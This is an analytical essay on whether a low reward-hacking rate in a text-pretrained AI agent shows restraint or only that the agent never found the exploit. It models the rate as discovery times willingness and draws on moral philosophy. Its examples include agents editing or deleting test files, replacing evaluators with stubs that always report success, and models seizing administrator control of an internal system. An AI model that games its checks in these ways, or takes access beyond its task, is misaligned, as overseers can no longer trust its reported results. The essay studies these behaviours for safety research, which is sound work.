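# Restraint or non-discovery: how text pretraining's effect on exploration confounds claims about an AI agent's dispositions

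## The comparison and what it is meant to show

An AI agent is a program in which a neural network chooses a series of actions, such as opening files, writing and running code, or searching the web, to pursue a goal. Most current agents are built on a language model, a network that developers first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. These agents sometimes cheat at their tasks but often don't, and AI safety researchers want to know why they behave well when they do. One possible reason is the human writing they were trained on. An obvious way to check is to build another agent from data that no person wrote, give it the same further training, and see which agent behaves worse.

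An agent may leave a dishonest shortcut unused because it is disposed against taking it, or because the shortcut never came up in anything the agent tried. Its record can look the same in both cases, so the check is less informative than it seems.

### Pretraining, reward and what an agent tries

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers exposing a network to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio over weeks or months, which produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task. With text, the network is given the start of a document and has to predict what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that this demands a lot of the network. For example, it needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked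 solution to 347 × 28, and some model of a man's motives to continue a story in which his friend wants a reference for a job the man secretly wants himself.

Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the network using scores for its actions. The network's policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from that policy. For a coding agent, a rollout could be everything it does between reading a bug report and submitting its fix. The reward is the attempt's numerical score, perhaps 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. An update then adjusts the network so that the actions in well-rewarded rollouts become more probable.

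Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the aim of all this as a formula. Training looks for the policy π with parameters θ that maximises the expected total reward over an attempt of at most H steps:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H \,\big]$$

Here τ is a rollout, r₁ is the reward for its first step, r₂ for its second and so on, and E is the average. When the only reward comes at the end, as with a test run, the sum is a single score for the whole attempt. The subscript under the E means that the average is over rollouts the policy itself produces. If a strategy never appears in those rollouts, it receives no reward, and no update can directly make it more likely.

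An agent explores when it tries actions whose payoff it has not yet learned. A coding agent that always edits the function named in the bug report will not learn what happens when it edits another file until it happens to do so in a rollout. What it tries first depends on its exploration prior, which is the probability it gives each strategy before reinforcement learning begins. For most current agents, that prior comes largely from human text, though it doesn't have to. Marks and colleagues mention networks that started from random parameters and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games.

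Rewards seldom capture everything their designers want. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning high reward without completing the intended task, and notes that training reinforces such behaviour just as it would reinforce a real solution. A strategy that earns reward this way is called an exploit. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists some early examples: a boat in a racing game that circled and collected bonus items instead of finishing the race, and a simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer thought it had grabbed it. The algorithms found these behaviours more or less by accident and high scores reinforced them, so there is no need to assume cunning.

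Power-seeking means acquiring access, resources or influence beyond what a task requires. Rogero reports that in 2026 OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal software-management systems for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out when the system crashed.

The last term is disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way when the occasion arises. Calling a glass fragile means that it would break if it fell, even if it never does. Likewise, saying that an agent has a disposition against cheating means that it would tend not to cheat if it had the chance. A record without cheating supports that claim only to the extent that the agent had chances to cheat.

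### Two agents that differ in one respect

In the matched comparison, researchers take two networks of the same design and size and pretrain one on human text and the other on an equal quantity of data that nobody wrote, such as industrial sensor readings or telescope records. Both networks then go through reinforcement learning with the same tasks, reward, number of rollouts and update rule. This produces a text-pretrained agent and a non-human-data agent. Pan and colleagues complain that the effect of a reward function is hard to isolate because the learning algorithm, the choice of data and the sampling procedure also affect the outcome. Matching is supposed to remove that difficulty by holding everything equal except the pretraining data.

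Astronomy offers plenty of raw material. Zhao and Ting (2026), in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, expect the Vera C. Rubin Observatory to catalogue tens of billions of sources and the Euclid telescope to image more than a billion galaxies. A network can learn from such records without human labels, for instance by compressing a star's spectrum into a short list of numbers and then rebuilding the spectrum from them. The transformer, the usual design for language models, can be used for this because it accepts any one-dimensional sequence. *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) and *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) already compared agents that started from different kinds of pretraining, but those agents learned from recorded attempts and did no exploring of their own.

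It is much less clear that the telescope data would help the agent. Zhao and Ting find that clear demonstrations of transfer (where what a network learned in one setting stays useful in another) are comparatively rare in astronomy, and that robust transfer is still uncommon outside language. An agent pretrained on spectra might have to work out from reward alone what a file is. So two agents of equal size, given equal reinforcement learning, might not be equally competent, and a real experiment would have to address that before anyone could draw conclusions about character. The comparison here assumes, for the sake of argument, that both agents do learn to handle the tasks.

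### Why anyone would run it

The comparison bears on a disagreement about where an AI system's good conduct comes from. Marks and colleagues think that pretraining on human text gives a network a large repertoire of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, the assistant's traits are largely human. Marks and colleagues allow that this may not hold for systems trained in very unfamiliar settings, such as those involving industrial sensors or genomic data. The non-human-data agent closely resembles such systems.

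The essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* claims that, in practice, an AI can get impressive abilities in only two ways. It can imitate people, who mostly aren't ruthless, so it won't be ruthless by default. Or it can search for whatever actions achieve an objective, as reinforcement learning agents do, in which case it will be ruthless by default. If that is right, removing the human text and keeping the reinforcement learning should produce a visibly more ruthless agent, and the matched comparison looks like a direct test.

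There is some reason to think that human conduct is worth imitating here. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that METR's human testers had a cash incentive to score well, and that METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models do. On rare occasions, testers cheated in easier ways, such as starting the clock late. But a network that predicts decent people need not be much like them. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that humane output is a mask, with something unknown and not very human-like behind it. Someone who holds that view will want better evidence than a record of good behaviour.

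The answer would also affect what developers do, because if the text is responsible for good dispositions, they can work on the text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried this by pretraining language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the material about AI systems. More positive discussion of AI in the data improved the models' alignment scores. This is evidence that pretraining matters, but every model in the study learned from text, so the result can't show what would happen without text. The study's central quantity is also a probability distribution over good and bad behaviours, and a bad behaviour can have low probability for more than one reason. The matched comparison has the same problem.

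### The test file

The example used throughout this argument is an agent whose task is to fix a small program that computes invoice totals and rounds some of them wrongly. A separate file holds the tests, each of which runs the program on a sample invoice and compares the result with the correct total. The agent can write to every file in the folder, including the test file. It earns a reward of 1 if the final test run shows no failures and 0 otherwise.

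The intended solution is to fix the rounding. The exploit, which earns the same reward of 1, is to replace the correct totals in the test file with the broken program's output or to delete the failing tests.

This is a familiar problem. *Coding or Cheating?* lists modifying or deleting tests among the known hacks in software tasks of this kind. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, deliberately leaves its test files editable and checks whether agents edit them. *Maco-RL* (2026), a system for training agents, isolates the protected test files and restores them so that an agent's changes can't affect its score. Tests are only one weak point. NIST, the American standards agency, observes that the ability to run code gives an agent many new, unintended ways to pass a task.

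Now suppose that researchers run the matched comparison on this task and look at 1,000 rollouts from each trained agent. The text-pretrained agent never alters the test file. The non-human-data agent alters it in 600. (The figures are invented, and the zero is generous. METR caught o3, an OpenAI model with a language model's usual pretraining, replacing a task's evaluator with a stub that reported success every time.)

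One possible explanation is that text pretraining gave the first agent better dispositions. Human writing about software treats tests as a standard that code has to meet, and treats tampering with them as cheating, so a network trained on that writing might well pick up the attitude along with the facts.

The difference could instead come from exploration. In human-written code and discussion, people fix a rounding error by editing the function that does the rounding. The text-pretrained agent's early rollouts do the same, and enough of them succeed for the updates to reinforce this approach. No rollout writes to the test file, so the agent never gets a reward for doing so. The non-human-data agent lacks these habits, so its early rollouts change files more or less haphazardly. A few of them change the test file, and the reward of 1 reinforces those edits. This account explains the results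 of 0 and 600 without assuming that either agent has a disposition for or against cheating.

We should also be slower to condemn an agent trained on non-human data. METR points out that the AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the game's objects represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was hacking. Similarly, to an agent trained on spectra, a test file may be just some bytes that change the score.

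### What kind of confound this is

According to *Confound* (Hopkins, 2019), which is written for students of child development, a confound is present when a significant result has two or more explanations, usually because the study could not control some extraneous variable. Villanova University's *Dealing with confounds (Reisberg, Ch. 3)* gives the example of an experiment in which people recognise real words better than made-up ones. Real words may be easier to recognise, but they also came later in the session, after everyone had had some practice, and practice alone could produce the same scores. Better statistics won't solve this problem, so the experimenter has to change the order.

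In the matched comparison, the exploration prior plays the role of practice. Researchers change the pretraining data to learn about dispositions, but the change also alters what the agent is likely to try. This fits the definition of confounding in a McGraw Hill glossary, where the variable of interest varies systematically together with another, unintended one, but not the narrower sense in OpenStax's *Key Terms*, where a confounding variable is an outside factor that affects both of the things under study. The exploration prior lies on one of the paths from the pretraining data to the agent's behaviour. So if the matching is sound, the comparison does establish that the text made the difference between 0 and 600. It doesn't establish whether the text did so by changing what the agent is disposed to do or by changing what it ever tried.

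The second path could plausibly explain a large gap. METR found reward hacking by o3 more than 43 times as common on one set of tasks as on another. It suggests that one reason is that the model could see the entire scoring function in the first set, which may have primed it to consider that kind of solution. METR also notes that those tasks may have been harder and that the surrounding software differed, so the factor of 43 does not measure the effect of visibility alone. Still, the same model with the same parameters attempted both sets, so it brought the same dispositions to each. If two agents had produced those rates on the same tasks, many readers would have attributed the gap to a difference in dispositions.

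## How failure to discover can look like restraint

The case against reading the matched comparison as a test of dispositions combines points that people have mostly made separately. The nearest earlier statement of part of it is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the best-rewarded behaviour, but Turner points out that they don't apply to agents that leave most actions untried, and every real agent does. His example is a person who would find certain drugs extremely rewarding but never travels to where they are. Turner's subject is whether agents come to value reward itself, and he says he has not analysed what happens when the agent starts out as a language model. With that added, and applied to two agents, the argument goes like this:

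1. Pretraining on human text concentrates an agent's exploration on strategies that people would find plausible.
2. Some exploits lie outside that region, and agents with other pretraining reach them.
3. Training ends before the text-pretrained agent stumbles on those exploits.
4. So a lower rate of reward hacking in the text-pretrained agent does not show restraint.

### What would have to be true

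Text pretraining concentrates exploration in the relevant sense only if it gives the exploit a lower probability than the other kind of pretraining does. Predictable wording isn't enough, because wording can vary separately from what the agent does. A thousand differently worded attempts could all edit the same rounding function. A resemblance between the agent's ideas and a person's isn't enough either, because people cheat and write about cheating. Programmers sometimes delete failing tests and other programmers complain about it, so a network trained on those complaints might try this sooner than a network trained on telescope records.

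The argument therefore works best for exploits that nobody would think to write about. Suppose a stray byte in the test file crashes the test program before it records any failures, and the reward function counts this as a clean run. Few people would try that, but an agent that edits files haphazardly might do it by accident. The argument still requires the haphazard agent to reach the exploit. If the crash needs one specific value out of 256 at one specific position out of 10,000, a random edit will cause it about once in 2.56 million tries. In that case neither the haphazard agent nor the pretrained one is likely to find it, and there is no gap to explain.

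Whether training ends before an agent discovers an exploit depends on the length of training as well as on the agent. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 mostly short training runs with about 19.3 million rollouts in total, or roughly 59,000 per run. An exploit that appears in one rollout out of 2,000 would turn up about 30 times in a run of that length, even if training never made it more common. For training to end too early, the exploit would have to be rarer or the run shorter. Models can also discover exploits without being told about them. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models received no advance information about hacks, and GPT-OSS, a language model that OpenAI released openly, still learned to replace the program that runs its commands with a dummy that always reports success.

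As long as nobody has ruled out the premises for the agents and task in question, a low hacking rate is not enough to infer restraint. To claim that non-discovery explains the low rate, one would need the premises to be true. The conclusion here is only the first, weaker claim, so someone can accept it and still believe on other grounds that the text-pretrained agent is restrained.

### One rate, two factors

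The chance that a rollout contains the exploit is a product:

$$q = c \times a$$

Here c is the chance that the exploit comes up during the rollout, and a is the chance that the agent takes it once it does. Since an agent can't take an exploit that never comes up, the equation follows from the rule for conditional probability. Non-discovery means that c is low, whereas restraint lowers a.

Suppose researchers measure both agents just before reinforcement learning, when q is the exploit's base rate. They find 0.01 for the non-human-data agent and 0.0005 for the text-pretrained agent, which is a twentyfold gap. Suppose also that c and a are known for the non-human-data agent. Two of the many possibilities for the text-pretrained agent are these:

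| Agent | c | a | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human-data agent | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Text-pretrained agent, if the exploit rarely comes up | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Text-pretrained agent, if it nearly always declines | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

If c is 0.001, the text-pretrained agent is no more restrained than the non-human-data agent. Both take the exploit half the time when it comes up, but it comes up only a twentieth as often for the text-pretrained agent. If c is 0.5, the exploit comes up in half of the text-pretrained agent's rollouts, 25 times as often as for the non-human-data agent, and the text-pretrained agent takes it once in a thousand opportunities. By that measure, it is 500 times more restrained.

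A natural response is to collect more rollouts. With independent rollouts, the probability of seeing k exploits in n attempts is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,(ca)^k\,(1-ca)^{n-k}$$

and c and a enter it only as a product. A million rollouts would contain about 500 exploits, give or take 22 or so, which fixes q quite precisely. But every pair of values that multiplies to 0.0005 predicts those 500 exploits equally well, from c = 0.0005 with a = 1 to c = 1 with a = 0.0005. Whatever odds someone gave to restraint over non-discovery beforehand, if both predicted the same q, the million rollouts leave those odds where they were.

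Published comparisons have the same ambiguity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model that had gone through further reinforcement learning. The extra training may have made the model more willing to take exploits, or it may have made it search more widely and find more of them. The survey treats the comparison as only suggestive. It also recommends that such reports state what opportunity the model had to inspect the tests or scoring code, which is information about c.

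Economists face this problem when they study what shoppers buy. A customer who never buys a certain brand may dislike it or may never have noticed it. *Filtering Down to Size* (2023) models choice as two steps, in which a person first narrows the menu to the options they consider and then picks one of those. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Molinari calls it "a formidable task" to learn people's preferences from their choices without knowing which options they considered. The remedy is to add a different kind of data. According to *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018), some economists have used surveys, and others have used advertising, on the assumption that it changes what people consider without changing what they like.

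Telling an agent about an exploit might make it aware of the exploit without making it more willing to use it, provided that the agent doesn't take the information as permission. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack unless researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. Such a request could make a model both more likely to find hacks and more willing to use them.

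Economists worry that what people consider may depend on what they prefer, and the same could be true of agents. An agent disposed against tampering with tests might avoid the test file altogether and so never find the opportunity. The equation still holds in that case, but the disposition has lowered c, so a low c no longer implies simple ignorance.

### Why training does not separate them

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably distinguish an agent that is averse to an exploit from one that hasn't found it, even given many attempts. An update can't reinforce an exploit that is missing from the sampled rollouts, whether the agent never thought of it or considered it and declined every time. If a rollout does use the exploit and earns a high reward, the update makes the exploit more probable, whatever had kept it rare. Aversion can prevent this only by making such rollouts uncommon, as ignorance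 also does.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that stores three probabilities for each programming problem: that a rollout is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is something else. It repeatedly draws simulated rollouts and adjusts the probabilities according to the rewards, using rules fitted to real training runs. It does not represent whether the model knows about a hack or is willing to use one. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when hacking would reach half of all rollouts in a model with 4 billion. For eight training set-ups that the simulator had not been fitted to, its median prediction was off by 11.3%. It is therefore possible to forecast hacking fairly well without distinguishing knowledge from willingness, though both may still matter, since the fitted rules could reflect their effects.

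A toy model makes the likeness exact. Suppose that one adjustable number in the network sets c and another sets a, each through the S-shaped logistic curve that keeps a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the exploit earns a fixed amount more than other rollouts do on average. Following the gradient of expected reward then raises the hacking rate at the speed

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = k\,q^2\left[(1-c)^2 + (1-a)^2\right]$$

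where t is training time and k combines the learning rate with the exploit's advantage in reward. Exchanging c and a makes no difference to the right-hand side. The agent for which the exploit rarely comes up (c = 0.001, a = 0.5) and the agent that nearly always declines it (c = 0.5, a = 0.001) are mirror images, so their hacking rates rise along the same curve. If training goes on for long enough, both end up with c and a close to 1, and the original difference is gone. Less lopsided agents would behave a little differently. With c and a both near 0.022, q is again 0.0005 but initially rises about 1.5 times as fast. Anyone hoping to read that off a training curve would have to contend with the variation between repeated runs of the same set-up, which Deng and colleagues found to be considerable.

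Real networks don't store the two factors in separate numbers, and two models with equally low hacking rates can hack at quite different rates after more training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models on programming problems whose tests had known loopholes. At regular intervals, they showed the current model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. Among models that were hacking in fewer than 5% of rollouts, those with low scores on these questions were hacking in about 5% of rollouts twenty training steps later, and those with high scores in 37%.

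The hacking rate at a given moment can miss knowledge of exploits that matters later, but asking the model to explain the exploits can show that a low rate is not due to ignorance. This doesn't quite measure c, because explaining an exploit on request differs from having it come up unprompted. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was hacking in 40% of rollouts and switched it to a reward based on the full set of tests. The rate fell to 3%, but the model could explain the exploits almost as well as before. After they restored the faulty reward, hacking reached a sustained 25% in only 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

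### Agents that do not deliberate

Splitting q into two factors makes most sense for an agent that writes out its reasoning before acting. If the reasoning mentions the test file as a way to get the reward, the exploit has come up. Counting such mentions will still underestimate how often exploits come up. Beigi and colleagues found that the model's written reasoning omitted about a third of the understanding of exploits that direct questions elicited.

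A small network that turns a picture of a maze directly into a move has no stage at which it considers an exploit and decides against it, so we need a substitute based on behaviour. Let c be the chance that a rollout reaches a state one action away from completing the exploit, and let a be the chance that the agent then takes that action. These events are easy to record in a maze. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested agents in small grid worlds and plotted which cell the agent occupied at each step. From such a record we can count how often the agent stood next to the square that triggers the exploit, and how often it then stepped onto that square.

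Software tasks need more detailed logging. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 attempts by agents, 314 of which contained reward hacking, and recorded the first observable condition that each agent later exploited. The agents did legitimate work before exploiting, so inspecting the starting state would not have been enough. To estimate *a*, researchers would also have to log the attempts in which the same condition arose and the agent did not exploit it.

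The substitute measures whether an agent had the opportunity to use the exploit, which can be a poor guide to whether the agent was aware of it. In the invoice task, an agent is one action away from the exploit whenever it has the test file open for editing. A text-pretrained agent may open that file routinely to learn what the program is supposed to do. It would then have a high c and a low a, and would look restrained even if it had never considered the exploit. The result also depends on what counts as one action. If a single command can delete the tests from anywhere in the folder, every rollout starts one action away from the exploit. This sets c to 1 for both agents and attributes the whole gap between them to a, which is the conclusion in dispute.

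Çağatan and Zhao describe a language model that had the opportunity to behave unsafely but behaved safely by mistake. In one of their grid worlds, a particular square may shut the agent down, and a safe agent should not try to avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden safety measure, where the estimated maximum was about 40. According to its written reasoning, it had mistaken the square for an item to collect. It moved onto the square, was shut down, and concluded that it must have picked up the item.

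### A hacking agent may only have been luckier

A difference in discovery can make the non-human-data agent look bad, as well as making the text-pretrained agent look good. In the example, both agents may take the exploit half the time it comes up. If so, the agent that hacks more does so because it finds the exploit more often, and it is no worse disposed than the other.

Repeated runs of the same set-up vary so much that a comparison between single runs of two set-ups could come out either way by chance. Repeating the training many times would average out this variation, but it would not help if one kind of pretraining makes the exploit come up more often in every run.

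An agent can even hack because it never found the honest strategy. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models on a simplified boat race in which the agent earns points by crossing arrow-marked squares in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Those with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended up with about 22 points and almost no progress around the track, although completing laps would have earned about 50. Lap-completing play never appeared in the training rollouts, so the updates could not reinforce it. The models' constant hacking is not evidence that they preferred cheating to racing, since honest racing would have earned more.

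A high hacking rate is still more informative than a low one, because it sets a minimum for the agent's tendency to take the exploit. Neither c nor a can be greater than 1, so neither can be smaller than q. If the non-human-data agent alters the test file in 600 of 1,000 rollouts, then a is at least about 0.6, however often the agent discovered the exploit. If the text-pretrained agent never alters the file, a could be anything from 0 to 1, since a low rate sets no maximum.

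The meaning of that floor depends on whether the agent can tell an exploit from a solution. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives two reasons to think the language models it tested were not hacking by accident. The models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and a model that had hacked once in a rollout almost always did so again. Repetition would be much weaker evidence of deliberate hacking in an agent pretrained on telescope records, because that agent might repeat an edit to the test file only because such edits had been rewarded before. The figure of 0.6 also describes that agent after training. Reinforcement could have produced most of it from a handful of accidental edits, in which case it is very little evidence of the dispositions the agent had when pretraining ended.

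## What counts as restraint

The agent in the invoice example leaves the tests alone while it repairs the rounding function. It doesn't change the weather either, but nobody would give it credit for that. The philosopher G. H. von Wright drew this distinction in the chapter *Act and Ability* of *Norm and Action* (1963), using the word "forbearing" for not-doing that is a form of conduct. An agent forbears to do something on a given occasion if and only if it can do the thing but doesn't. Nobody can change the weather, so nobody forbears to change it. Someone standing next to a closed window doesn't forbear to close it, because it is already shut.

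This definition is deliberately weak, as it doesn't require the agent to know it had the chance. Forbearance is stronger if the agent knows it can do the thing, and stronger still if it also decides not to. It is strongest if the agent decides this despite a temptation, in which case we might say that it abstains.

The text-pretrained agent that never altered the test file in 1,000 rollouts showed restraint in the weakest sense. It had write access and could have deleted the failing tests but didn't. The matched comparison would have to show a stronger form of restraint to support a claim about dispositions.

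### Four conditions

An agent shows restraint towards an exploit on a particular occasion if it doesn't try to use the exploit and the following are all true:

1. It has an opportunity to use the exploit, or at least to try.
2. It is able to carry the exploit out, or at least has some idea of how to go about it.
3. It is aware of the exploit, in the sense that the exploit comes up during that attempt at the task.
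4. It leaves the exploit alone because of a disposition against taking it.

In the equation q = c × a, awareness is part of c and the disposition is part of a. The fourth condition replaces the decision in von Wright's account, because an agent might be so firmly set against an exploit that it has nothing to decide.

Opportunity and ability are easy to confuse because we use the word "can" for both. Von Wright's example is a door with a complicated lock. If I fumble with the lock and the door happens to open, then I could open it on that occasion, but this doesn't entitle me to say that I can open doors of that type. For that, I would have to succeed on most occasions without much trial and error. An agent that edits files haphazardly and once crashes the test program by luck is like the person fumbling with the lock. It has used the exploit but doesn't yet have the ability to, so its failure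 to crash the program in the next rollout isn't restraint.

Preventing someone from doing something on one occasion doesn't remove their ability to do it. For example, Maco-RL's protection of the test files stops an agent from benefiting by editing them, but the agent is still just as able to edit files elsewhere.

Psychologists similarly distinguish competence, what someone knows how to do, from performance, what they actually do on a given occasion. A child who can subtract may still get a sum wrong because she is tired. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that she can't subtract, and a rollout without the exploit is weak evidence that the agent couldn't have carried it out. But a person or an agent may not do something they are able to do for many reasons, including distraction and not noticing the chance, and restraint is only one of them.

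The words "doesn't try" are there to exclude failed attempts, which von Wright counts as forbearing if the agent was able to do the thing. By his rule, an agent that tries to delete the failing tests but mistypes the file name has forborne to delete them. He allows that we could define forbearing differently, and anyone studying an agent's dispositions should.

An agent can also show restraint when the exploit wouldn't have worked, by choosing not to try it. Von Wright imagines a man on the bank of a river that is too wide for him to swim across, although the man isn't certain of this. He can't forbear to swim across, because he isn't able to, but he can forbear to try by staying out of the water. Similarly, suppose that the test file is secretly write-protected, and that an agent believes it could edit the file but leaves it alone because it is set against tampering. The agent has refrained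 from trying, and that is as informative about its dispositions as if the file had been editable.

### The shop, the spare key and the interruption tile

Someone who has never visited a shop has never stolen from it, but she hasn't shown restraint, because she never had the opportunity to steal. She may be honest, but her record at that shop isn't evidence either way.

If she stays away because she disapproves of stealing and doesn't trust herself near the shelves, she does show restraint, but about entering the shop rather than about stealing from it. Similarly, an agent that never opens the test file because it is against tampering shows restraint about opening the file rather than about tampering, as long as it has some idea of what it is avoiding.

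A model might be able to describe an exploit when asked, yet never generate the idea while working on a task. It is like a woman who knows where her neighbour hides a spare key and walks past the house every morning without thinking of letting herself in. She has the opportunity, the ability and the knowledge to enter, and she could tell you where the key is if you asked. But it would be strange to call her behaviour restraint, because the idea of going in never occurs to her.

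She knows that she could get in, so she arguably forbears in the second of von Wright's four senses. But she doesn't meet the awareness condition, because getting in doesn't occur to her on those mornings. The stricter standard suits the matched comparison better. If an exploit never occurs to the agent while it works, a disposition against taking it has had no chance to affect its behavior, even if the agent could have described the exploit in an interview. A small change in the task's wording might bring the exploit to mind, and the earlier rollouts would be little help in predicting what the agent would do then.

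An agent can also do the safe thing by mistake, as Qwen3-235B-Thinking did when it mistook the tile that shuts the agent down for an item to collect. Çağatan and Zhao had told the models which moves they could make, but not the objective, the rewards or what would count as safe. The Qwen model's hidden safety score of 41 was far above GPT-5-mini's −17.77, although the reward it received averaged −1.64. Çağatan and Zhao call the high safety score accidental, but someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that the Qwen model was much more willing than GPT-5-mini to accept being shut down, even if that lowered its own score.

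The model wasn't aware that shutdown was at stake, so the awareness condition fails, and its behavior can be explained without a disposition to accept shutdown. If the mistake had been corrected, the model might have walked onto the tile anyway or gone out of its way to avoid it, and the score is compatible with both. If the tile had been a hazard that a safe agent should avoid, the same misunderstanding would have looked like recklessness.

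### When the option never comes to mind

It seems odd to deny credit to a woman who has her neighbor's key and never thinks of using it to steal. Most of us would rather live next door to her than to someone who regularly considers burglary and decides against it.

The best-known version of this thought is in Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), which describes a man who regards certain actions as unthinkable. He wouldn't entertain the idea of doing them, and the evidence of this may be that they "simply would not come into his head". Even treating them as alternatives would seem to him dishonourable or absurd. If his character keeps these options out of his mind, it seems perverse to make awareness a condition of restraint, because we would then credit people who contemplate terrible things but not people who are too decent to think of them.

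The same could be true of the text-pretrained agent. Reading so much human writing about software may have made deleting the tests unthinkable for it. If so, its failure to think of the exploit would itself be the good disposition, and non-discovery would no longer be an alternative to a moral explanation.

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, reaches a related view through Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence. A continent person does the right thing but has to overcome an inclination to do otherwise. McDowell thinks this distinction becomes unintelligible if we picture the virtuous person weighing reasons on both sides. If she gives danger some weight as a reason to run away, we could just as well say that she has an equally strong inclination to run away. His answer is that when courage requires her to stay, the competing reason is silenced, so she doesn't see the risk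 to her life as any reason to leave in that situation. By this standard, the best kind of restraint doesn't involve temptation, so the four conditions don't require it.

Someone can still be aware of a silenced consideration. *Virtuous Construal* (Vigani 2019) defends McDowell's view and stresses that courageous people are aware of the risks they take. A temperate person who passes up chocolate cake knows that it is delicious. Similarly, an agent could notice that the test file is editable, see that editing it would earn the reward, and give this no weight. That agent would meet the awareness condition without having to struggle against temptation.

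McDowell also excludes reliable behaviour that comes from blind habit. He says that we call a lioness courageous only by courtesy when she defends her cubs, because she doesn't act for the reason that the situation requires it. An agent that edits the function named in the bug report merely because programmers usually do would be excluded for a similar reason. Its habit keeps it away from the test file, but would do so just as reliably if editing that file were right.

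Williams's unthinkable options are harder to accommodate, since they don't come to mind at all. But his later essay *Moral incapacity* (1995) contains much of the answer. In it he briefly considers someone who couldn't have done something because it would never have entered his head. Williams says this may be a virtue, but it can also be a failing, such as feebleness. The important question is whether the incapacity has to do with the person's character. So even on Williams's view, we need to know why the exploit never came up before we can decide whether to admire the agent.

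*Practical Necessity and the Constitution of Character* (Altshuler, 2013) explains how Williams separates moral incapacities from merely psychological ones. Someone with a psychological incapacity would fail if he tried, whereas someone with a moral incapacity won't try. A moral incapacity also expresses the conclusion of a deliberation, in which the person brings his general dispositions to bear on a particular case. In Altshuler's example, a butler disposed to be honest finds that he has to say yes when a constable asks whether his master is at home.

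The deliberation can be hypothetical, as long as the person's dispositions could have led him to the same conclusion if he had thought about it. *Moral incapacity and deliberation*, a reply to Williams, uses this point to deal with apparent counterexamples, though it argues that Williams's account needs an addition to cover the morally unthinkable.

If an exploit never appears in an agent's rollouts, researchers can point it out and see whether the agent still avoids it. The agent should refuse to use the exploit if its character had kept it from doing so before, but may well start using it if it had merely never come across it.

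Vigani applies a similar test to people. A man drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing. An honest woman walking behind him would return it, and a vicious one would pocket it. If someone suggested to either woman that she do what the other would do, she would probably ask why in the world she would do that. Someone who returns the money only after a struggle wouldn't be puzzled by the suggestion to keep it. An agent's reaction to hearing about an exploit could therefore be informative, as well as its choice. Puzzlement alone isn't a sign of virtue, though, because the vicious woman is puzzled too.

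One can use this test without accepting McDowell's account of virtue. Baxley, in *The price of virtue* (2007), argues that virtue can involve loss and that a wise person recognises this. Vigani discusses Jeffrey Seidman's example of a shopkeeper who can save his business only by being dishonest. He has struggled so hard to keep the shop open that it is hard to believe he loses nothing by staying honest. A shopkeeper who feels the loss and one for whom the reason to cheat is silenced could both refuse, but they might act differently when more is at stake. An agent that weighs the reward against its scruples could refuse to tamper with the tests when the reward is 1 but agree when it is 100.

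Pointing out the option could also change the agent. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, Williams describes how people who start asking which extreme situations could justify an unthinkable act can lose their inhibitions about it in less extreme ones. Similarly, an agent that uses an exploit after hearing about it may have had a real aversion that the conversation weakened, especially if it took the information as permission. Using the exploit after a neutral mention is better evidence that the agent had no aversion than using it after encouragement.

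A refusal doesn't fully explain the agent's earlier record either. The agent may be disposed against the exploit but never have come across it in the original 1,000 rollouts, in which case the disposition isn't why it never used the exploit there. We would still have learned that the agent has the disposition, and someone deciding whether to trust the agent would probably find that more useful than an explanation of the earlier record.

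An agent for which cheating is unthinkable may be better than one that knows about cheating and refuses, as long as the first agent never learns of an exploit. But agents read web pages, code comments and error messages, any of which might describe one. If the agent's good behaviour ends the first time this happens, cheating was never unthinkable for it in Williams's sense.

### One omission, several motives

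Even an agent that knows about an exploit and declines it may do so for reasons that have little to do with honesty. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (Riché, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes action exploration, which concerns what the model does, from motivation exploration, which concerns why the model does it and how it perceives itself while doing it. Both happen at the same time during reinforcement learning. A motivation in this sense can be any fairly general tendency behind the action that would also affect what the model does in other situations, whether or not the model feels it.

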